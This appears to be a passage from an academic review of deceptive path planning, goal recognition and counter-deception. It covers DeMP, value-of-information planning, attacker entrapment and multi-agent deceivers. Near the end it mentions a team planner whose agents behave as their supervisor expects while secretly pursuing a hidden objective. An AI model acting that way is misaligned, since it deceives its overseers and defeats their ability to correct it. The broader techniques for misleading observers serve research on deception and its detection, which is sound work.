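| (5,6) | 15 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| (8,6), the real goal | 18 | 0.56 | 0.9997 | 0.92 |

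The agent does most of its deceiving in the first ten moves, but the recogniser detects nothing unusual because the decoy goal explains every one of them. Its confidence starts to fall when the agent turns back, and from column 5 onwards this weakens a conclusion that has become correct. Changing β does not alter the ranking of the goals, so the adjustment is better suited to raising an alarm than to identifying the real goal. Masters and Sardina suggest that a low rationality score could call for extra surveillance, perhaps by humans. However, an agent may also score low because it is drunk or because the observer has misjudged its costs.

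Suspicion can also mislead an observer about honest agents, as it may have done to the forewarned participants in Liu and colleagues' study.

Observers who expect deception may benefit more from extra evidence than from being more suspicious. In *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents Through Planning and Gaze*, Le and colleagues (2021) combined people's actions with where they were looking. They tested their models on data from 30 people playing a navigation game and 40 playing the board game Ticket to Ride. One model gave promising results in both studies compared with the previous best. Gaze can be ambiguous too, and the models have to allow for that.

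### Observers with human failings

Deception is possible without hidden information. Hespanha points out that in a game like chess, a player who can calculate every outcome can deceive an opponent who looks only N moves ahead by offering a move that seems good within those N moves but is ruinous later. People exploited early chess programs this way.

Masters and colleagues built limits of this kind into the observer in their 2021 work on extended goal recognition. Their formal problem includes the usual domain, start, candidate goals and priors. It adds a sequence of sets, each containing all the events that the observer could notice at one moment, and a *magnitude* for each event, which measures how strongly it attracts attention. The solution is the goal that the observer will believe the agent has.

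The first failing is confirmation bias. At each step the model takes ĝ, the goal that she previously thought most likely, and measures how well the latest move fits it:

confidence = exp(optc(previous position, ĝ) − optc(current position, ĝ) − optc(previous position, current position))

This equals 1 if the move lies on an optimal path to ĝ, and is lower otherwise. Her new belief is

P(g) ∝ previous P(g) · exp(−confidence · cost difference)

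In one example, an agent zigzags between two goals and ends at a third. When it arrives, an ordinary recogniser assigns the third goal a probability of 49%, higher than either of the other two. The biased observer still assigns 96% to the first goal the agent seemed to approach. On Ramírez and Geffner's noisy walk, an observer that only carries each belief forward as the next prior still favours goal D after the agent has reached E.

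Masters and colleagues conclude that false beliefs can persist beyond both the radius of maximum probability and worst-case distinctiveness. They are right that these limits apply only to certain observers, but their own model goes to the other extreme. On path C, an observer who notices and remembers everything has a confidence of 1 for nearly every move on the way to the decoy goal and only 0.14 for each move away from it. When the agent reaches the real goal, she is still almost certain that it is aiming for the decoy, and the agent would have to stay there for nine more time steps before she changed her mind.

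Few people are that stubborn. The modelled observer is because the cost difference already covers the whole journey, so multiplying it into the previous belief counts the early moves again at every step. Masters and colleagues argue that each step's probabilities should become the next step's priors, which would be correct if each step added only the evidence of the newest move. The double counting may still capture the direction of human error, but its strength needs to be measured.

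The second failing is selective attention. When several events happen at once, the observer stores only the one with the highest product of relative magnitude and relevance. Relevance is again the rationality measure, so an event is relevant if it continues an efficient route to some candidate goal. With extra effort, the agent can raise or lower an event's magnitude. It can also stage a second, false route that makes more sense than the real one. In the paper's example, the false route is perfectly efficient and the real one is not, so the observer stores only the false sightings and gives the wrong goal a probability of 0.985. Magicians often build tricks this way, with a plain story for the audience and a secret one alongside it.

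The third is forgetting. The magnitude of each stored event shrinks by a constant factor at every step until the event drops out of memory, and the observer treats the earliest event she still remembers as the starting point. If she has forgotten where the convoy came from, she will judge its efficiency from the wrong town. Forgetting can also hurt the deceiver, because an observer who had forgotten the first half of path C would see an agent leave the top-left corner and head straight for the real goal.

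The evidence for the model consists of worked examples on small grids, supported by established findings in psychology. The examples show that these failings are enough to produce lasting false beliefs in a fully visible world, but not how often people would hold such beliefs.

### Starting from the opponent's reaction

Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021), in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, propose using such failings in military simulations. They object that most deceptive planners treat deception as the goal and measure success by how badly a recogniser performs, whereas a commander deceives to achieve something else. They suggest building deception into the observe–orient–decide–act loop, a standard model of how fighter pilots make decisions.

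The agent does most of the work in the orient phase. It first imagines that its opponent is cooperative and lists the *permissive behaviours*, the things the opponent could do that would let the agent succeed. It then works out which beliefs would lead a real opponent to do these things. Finally, it looks for *deceptive affordances*, properties of the situation that let it create those beliefs, such as a faulty sensor or a known bias. For the convoy, a permissive behaviour would be the opponent sending the assassin to the wrong city. The required belief would be that the VIP is going there, and the affordance might be a stretch of road without cameras.

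The plan comes last, the reverse of the order in most path-planning work. Benke and colleagues argue that the agent doesn't need to test separately whether deception is worthwhile, because it will choose an honest plan if one achieves the goal more efficiently.

The paper sets out a position and reports no implementation or experiment. Its hardest step is finding affordances that nobody has written down. Benke and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover them by experimenting in its environment, but an opponent who expects deception might notice the experiments and learn from them too.

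## Observers who learn, intervene or are several, 2022–2026

Cao and colleagues studied an opponent who learns from the deceiver's own journeys. In *repeated deceptive path planning*, as they call it, an agent travels many times, and each journey has four steps:

1. The agent travels to its real goal.
2. The observer sees the first part of the path and gives each candidate goal a probability.
3. The observer finds out the full path and the real goal, and retrains on them.
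4. The agent finds out the probabilities from step 2 and adjusts its policy.

This approach drops the fixed recogniser that earlier planners relied on. The observer still starts out naive, knows the candidate goals, and watches without intervening.

The observer in the tests was a recurrent neural network, which reads a path one position at a time. It saw between 40% and 60% of each deceptive journey before guessing the goal, and made one small correction afterwards. The agents moved on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells, with large obstacles and five candidate goals. Each run lasted 400 journeys, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

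The ambiguity model deceived this observer fairly well at first, because the observer's network had trained only on shortest paths until then. But the model hardly varies its path, so the network learned to associate the start of that path with its destination. The observer also got better at predicting the goals of DEAM, of an honest agent and of an agent that reacted to the observer's latest prediction. By the last journey, it recognised all four agents' goals early in the path.

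### One journey behind

The reactive agent's failure is the least obvious, since it also learns after every journey. A small game on the running grid shows why it fails. Each day, a coin toss decides which top corner is the real goal. The agent then takes path A, which is honest, path C, which exaggerates, or the mirror image of either. The observer expects honesty on the first day, and after that she expects the same method as the day before. A reactive agent repeats a method that worked and changes one that failed. The other agent in the table knows how the observer learns.

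| Day | Reactive agent | Observer fooled | Anticipating agent | Observer fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exaggerates | yes | exaggerates | yes |
| 2 | exaggerates | no | honest | yes |
| 3 | honest | yes | exaggerates | yes |
| 4 | honest | no | honest | yes |

The reactive agent chooses each method to suit the observer as she was the day before, but she has changed since then. The anticipating agent always wins as long as it is right about how she learns. If she noticed that it alternates, she would catch it every day. An agent playing the equilibrium strategy would lie at random half the time and fool her on half the days, whatever she learned.

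Cao and colleagues' method, *deceptive meta planning* or DeMP, tries to anticipate the observer by learning at two speeds. The faster level resembles the reactive agent. Besides its ordinary reward for arriving, the agent earns a bonus of

(1 − P(real goal | part seen)) × reward for arriving

The reward for arriving is 100 and a straight move costs 1, so lowering the observer's probability by 0.1 is worth about ten extra moves. A second term penalises the agent if her probabilities are far from equal. After each journey, the program changes the policy's parameters θ a little to reduce the resulting loss:

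new θ = θ − 0.001 · gradient of the loss

The slower level adjusts the policy from which the agent starts. After two journeys, the program measures the loss of the adapted policy and moves the original parameters θ₀ in the direction that reduces it:

new θ₀ = θ₀ − 0.0001 · gradient of the adapted policy's loss

The next pair of journeys begins from the new θ₀. The updates are meant to find a starting policy that does well after both sides have learned, even if another policy would do better against the current observer. If the program updates θ₀ after every journey, DeMP behaves much like the reactive agent and gradually becomes less deceptive, but if it waits too long between updates, θ₀ becomes outdated.

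Throughout the 400 journeys, on both sizes of grid, the observer assigned a lower probability to the real goal with DeMP than with the other four agents, though DeMP's paths were slightly longer. Cao and colleagues also added a pirate like Lewis and Miller's, guided by the observer's predictions, and ran 100 chases with agents and observers taken from three stages of training. The pirate caught every kind of agent more often as the observer improved, but it caught DeMP least often at each stage, and DeMP's rate of capture rose more slowly than the others'.

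### What DeMP is told

The proof that DeMP anticipates the observer depends on a term for how the agent's path will change her parameters. To calculate this term, the agent would need detailed knowledge of her learning rule, but the four steps give it only her predictions. Cao and colleagues' stated update rule omits the term, and their program also leaves out second-order terms to save time, so the proof describes a different algorithm from the one they tested. The variety of DeMP's paths may explain the results better than anticipation does. Over the 400 journeys, its paths kept spreading into new parts of the map, while the reactive agent's stayed much alike.

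Most deceivers could not expect to see even the observer's predictions. A convoy's planner may learn which city the assassin was waiting in, but not that the observer gave that city a probability of 0.45 and the real destination 0.30. A planner could instead train a substitute for the observer. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by Nichols and colleagues in which the observer is a trained network and the planner consults a separately trained network of its own. Nobody has shown that DeMP would still work with such a substitute, whose errors might grow as the real observer changed.

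The observer may also be weaker than she appears. Cao and colleagues write in one place that they draw a new real goal for every journey, and in another that they draw the start and goal at the beginning of a run. The second fits their agent better, since its policy takes only its own position as input and so could not adapt to a new goal. But if all 400 journeys in a run had the same goal, an observer who remembered the earlier journeys could have predicted the goal of the last few hundred without watching the agent.

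### An observer who can block the road

The agent in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* plans for what the observer will do, whereas Cao and colleagues' agent doesn't plan for the pirate who acts on the observer's belief. The observer can carry out one intervention from a list, each of which closes part of the map or raises the cost of some moves. She picks the one that she expects to give the agent the highest path cost.

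Let b(G) be her probability for goal G, and J(i, G) the cost of reaching G after intervention i. The expected damage of her best choice is the *observer's value of belief*:

max over i of Σ b(G) · J(i, G)

What that choice actually costs the agent is the *agent's value of belief*:

J(i\*, gᵣ), where i\* is the intervention she picks

An agent that minimises the first quantity tries to leave the observer without a damaging option, usually by keeping her unsure, while one that minimises the second tries to make her pick the wrong option. Her beliefs come from Savas and colleagues' formula, so she is still a naive observer who expects the agent to act efficiently. The agent knows every intervention on her list.

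In the running grid example, suppose she can set up either a heavy roadblock at one top corner, which adds 10 to the cost of entering that corner, or a lighter one at each corner, which adds 6.

| Intervention | Cost of reaching the real goal | Cost of reaching the decoy | She picks it if P(real goal) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy block at the real goal | 20 | 10 | above 0.6 |
| Light blocks at both | 16 | 16 | between 0.4 and 0.6 |
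| Heavy block at the decoy | 10 | 20 | below 0.4 |

In column 4 she is undecided and picks the light blocks. One step left lowers the probability she gives the real goal to 0.12, so she picks the heavy block at the decoy, which does not harm the agent. Further steps left make her more certain but do not change what she does. The next table compares Savas and colleagues' exaggeration cost with the agent's value of belief, each summed over the cells of a path before the goal.

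| Path | Moves | Exaggeration cost | Agent's value of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18.7 | 196 |
| B | 10 | 12.7 | 172 |
| Left 1, up 6, right 5 | 12 | 9.4 | 162 |
| F (left 3, up 6, right 7) | 16 | 8.3 | 202 |

A planner that minimises the exaggeration cost chooses path F, which takes four more moves to strengthen a belief that is already strong enough. A planner using the new objective chooses the smaller detour. The new objective also deals with one of the faults Lewis and Miller found in their own agent, which wasted moves lowering the pirate's confidence without changing his course.

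As in Savas and colleagues' work, a linear program finds the best policy, and a discount on cells far from the start controls how much deception the policy includes. The program needs a set of soft values for every pair of goal and intervention, so computation grows in proportion to the number of interventions. A cautious planner that prepares for the worst obstacle at any moment has to track which obstacles it knows about, so its computation roughly doubles with each added obstacle.

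### When the intervention comes

The researchers tested the method on two small grids where the observer could place one obstacle. On the first grid, the agent feinted to the right to draw the obstacle there, leaving its shortest path open. Savas and colleagues' planner mostly returned shortest paths on this grid. On the second grid, the observer could not hinder journeys to the goals in the lower half. Savas and colleagues' planner made detours for those goals too, while the new method ignored them.

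In a further test, the observer placed her obstacle at a fixed time, and the agent then took the shortest remaining path. The results depended heavily on the timing. Each grid had a period when the agent's position strongly affected her belief and the obstacle strongly affected the agent's journey. On the first grid, this period ran from step 1 to step 5, and the new method led to shorter journeys than Savas and colleagues' methods. On the second, it ran from step 19 to step 30. The new method beat exaggeration throughout and tended to beat ambiguity until step 26, after which ambiguity did better. In both periods, the new method did at least about as well as the cautious planner. Outside them, the results were mixed, and Savas and colleagues' methods did better on the first grid.

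The observer in these tests chooses which obstacle to place but not when to place it. In the roadblock example, an observer who could wait would let the agent finish its detour and put the heavy block at the right-hand corner once the agent had turned right. The objective also calculates how much each obstacle adds to the journey from the start, so it omits the distance the agent has to walk back if the observer closes a gap just as the agent reaches it. The test totals did include that distance.

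### Blocking what every goal needs

The simplest form of counter-planning is to recognise the agent's goal and then destroy something the agent needs to reach it. A deceiver can exploit this by making the observer destroy the wrong thing. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) describes how an observer can act before the goal is clear. The observer looks for a landmark required by every goal the agent may have, and plans to remove it. If the landmark cannot be restored, all of those goals become unreachable.

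Landmarks that are already true at the start also count, because the preventing agent can still make them false. Wilken and colleagues found such landmarks useless for recognising a goal, but they may be the best targets for blocking one. If all five of the convoy's possible routes cross the same bridge, "the bridge is open" is such a landmark. An observer who can close the bridge in time can stop the convoy without knowing its destination, so hiding the destination doesn't help the convoy.

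On the open grid, the two goals share no landmark except the agent's starting cell, so this observer can do nothing once the agent has left it. Ambiguity helps an agent on maps between these extremes. The more goals the observer considers, the fewer landmarks they are likely to share. She may be tempted to shorten her list, which makes false beliefs dangerous. If the convoy leads her to rule out its real destination, she may close a bridge it never meant to cross. The method therefore lets the observer intervene without identifying a single goal, but her list must still contain the real one.

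### A trap that looks like chance

*Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) makes the observer the deceiver. In its example, a thief enters a showroom to steal a diamond. He has a map and believes that whenever he enters a room with several doors, one opens at random. A hidden defender actually chooses the door, and some rooms are traps. Computer security uses a similar device, the *honeypot*, a fake system that attracts intruders. Designers usually set up honeypots in advance, whereas this defender responds to each of the thief's moves.

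The defender's problem is a Markov decision process. A state consists of the thief's position, the action he is about to take, and how many more steps the defender may interfere for. At each step, the defender either does nothing or picks one of the outcomes the thief considers possible. It expects him to choose better actions more often, but allows for mistakes. Its reward is the negative of his, so it looks for a policy that leads him into a trap or, failing that, to a place where he has little to gain.

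This attacker doesn't know that anyone is watching, unlike the agents in deceptive path-planning. The defender also has an easier task than a goal recogniser, because it already knows the attacker's goal. Cates and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty about the attacker's beliefs later.

They tested the defender on four standard problems with randomly placed traps, where moves did not go as intended half the time. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five layouts. The attacker's value is his expected reward, with later rewards counting for less.

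| Problem | Attacker's value alone | Attacker's value with defender | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 4 × 4 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.5 s |
| Grid, 9 × 9 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 95 s |
| Four rooms, 6 × 6 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 21 s |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 63 s |
| Collecting rocks, 6 × 6 | 869 | 0 | 273 s |
| Avoiding puddles, step of 0.2 | 529 | 0 | 0.1 s |

A value of zero in the last two rows means the defender could guarantee a capture. These problems had few barriers, so the defender could steer the attacker almost anywhere. Planning for the two larger rock-collecting grids did not finish within 30 minutes.

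The defender limits interference to avoid suspicion. Cates and colleagues assume that the attacker starts with equal belief in two hypotheses, that his model of the building is right and that he doesn't understand the building at all, so any action is equally likely to lead to any state. The defender must stop interfering before the shortest sequence of events that the second hypothesis would explain better.

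They illustrate the danger with a thief who stays in one room and sees the same door open every time, but their test cannot detect this pattern. With three doors, any door's opening has a probability of 1/3 under his own model. If the showroom has 20 positions, the probability under the other hypothesis is 1/20. Every opening therefore strengthens his trust in his own model, even if the same door opens a hundred times in a row. The limit probably had little effect in the grid tests either. If a move can go astray in at most three directions with equal probability, each error has a probability of at least 1/6, well above the 1/16 that the second hypothesis gives it on a 4 × 4 grid. The program would then find no suspicious sequence and return its maximum of 15 steps.

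A real thief would more likely suspect that someone was holding the door. Suppose he initially puts the probability of this at one in a thousand. Each time the door opens, the odds triple, so after seven openings he thinks it more likely than not. A defender who planned for that suspicion would have to vary the doors and would catch fewer thieves.

### Friends and enemies on the same route

All the observers so far are opponents and come one at a time. Yammanuru and colleagues plan motion for a robot that has several observers, some friendly and some hostile, each of whom sees only part of the area. An observer's *motive* is a number from −1 for hostile to 1 for friendly. The robot scores a path for each of them by

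legibility = ∫ P(real goal | part seen up to t) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

where T is the length of time the robot is in view. This is the average probability that the observer gives the real goal, with early moments counting most. Illegibility is 1 minus legibility. The robot looks for the path with the highest total of legibility to friends and illegibility to enemies, each weighted by the strength of the motive.

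The observers all use Dragan and colleagues' formula, so they expect the robot to move efficiently. The robot knows what each observer can see and whether that observer is an ally or an adversary, and neither changes. Kulkarni and colleagues had already combined revealing a goal to an ally with hiding it from an adversary, in task planning where the two observers had different sensors.

The cost function jumps at the edges of the visible areas, which rules out gradient descent. The program instead tries 100 random variations of the path at a time and moves towards the better ones. The path can either suggest a decoy goal to hostile observers or stay out of their sight. The table gives the legibility scores.

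| Observers | Path | Friendly | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile | straight | – | 0.440 |
| | decoy | – | 0.266 |
| | avoiding | – | 0 |
| Views partly overlap | straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | avoiding | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friend (1) sees part of what the enemy (−0.25) sees | straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Enemy (−1) sees part of what the friend (0.25) sees | straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
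| | decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

The robot does well when each observer sees something the other doesn't. When one observer sees only part of what the other sees, both scores fall by nearly the same amount, because the observers apply the same formula to almost the same movements. The robot then has to choose which observer matters more, and it does not always choose well. With the strong friend and the weak enemy, the straight path is better than the program's path by Yammanuru and colleagues' own objective. The straight path totals 0.431 + 0.25 × 0.558, or 0.571, while the program's path totals 0.540.

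The zeros for avoidance are also misleading, because they come from a rule that sets the real goal's probability to zero when the observer sees nothing. An observer who sees nothing would keep her priors, which give each of three equally likely goals a probability of one third. By that standard, the decoy paths, at 0.266 and 0.294, hide the goal better than staying out of sight.

### Deception by teams

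Most planners for a single deceiver work out the whole route in advance. Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, plan only a few moves at a time, so that an agent or a team can respond to new obstacles and changing goals. The program lists every short sequence of moves, gives each a cost, and picks one at random with

probability ∝ exp(−λ · cost)

The agent makes some or all of these moves, then plans again. A larger λ means less randomness. The cost falls as the agent nears its real goal or the decoy, and a schedule shifts weight from the decoy to the real goal during the journey. With suitable settings, the agent closely followed a path from Savas and colleagues' linear program. It could also follow a moving decoy.

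An agent can move closer to the decoy without making an observer believe the decoy is its goal. An agent on the running grid could look one move ahead and give all the weight to the decoy, with λ = 0.8 and a weight of 4, as in one of Fang and colleagues' tests. Its first move would be up with probability 0.69, left with 0.26 and right with 0.05. Moving up shortens the straight-line distance to the decoy the most, but it does the same for the real goal, so the most likely move doesn't help a cost-based observer tell which goal the agent is pursuing.

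For a team, the program adds cost terms that depend on several agents and chooses their moves together, so the number of combinations grows quickly with team size. With four possible moves per step and three steps of planning, the program has 64 sequences to compare for one agent, 4,096 combinations for two, and nearly 17 million for four, before it rules any out. Agents whose costs don't depend on each other can plan separately, and Fang and colleagues suggest standard ways of pruning the search for the rest.

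They simulated three kinds of team:

- Two agents shared a budget of 1,500 units and could spend 450 of them on detours. If each move cost one agent four times as much as the other, the agent with cheaper moves made the larger detours.
- Two pairs of robots carried rigid bars through two doors. One pair went straight to its door, and the other headed for the same door before turning to its own.
- In a volleyball attack, three runners threatened one side of the net while a fourth kept the other side open for the real attack. The program penalised any split other than three to one, but left open which runner went where.

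Fang and colleagues describe a team planner in which the agents first spread out over the candidate goals in a misleading pattern and later move to the real one. In another planner, the agents behave as their supervisor expects while trying to ensure that at least one of them achieves a hidden objective.

Fang and colleagues allow for several agents and for goals that change along the way, but their observer remains passive and expects the shortest path. They measure deception by comparing the direction of the agent's movement with the directions of the two goals. In one test with an obstacle, all 500 paths pointed more towards the decoy on average, which shows that the planner followed its cost function. No recogniser or person tried to guess the goals in any of the tests. In the volleyball example, an opponent who had seen a few attacks could send the blockers to the side with one runner.
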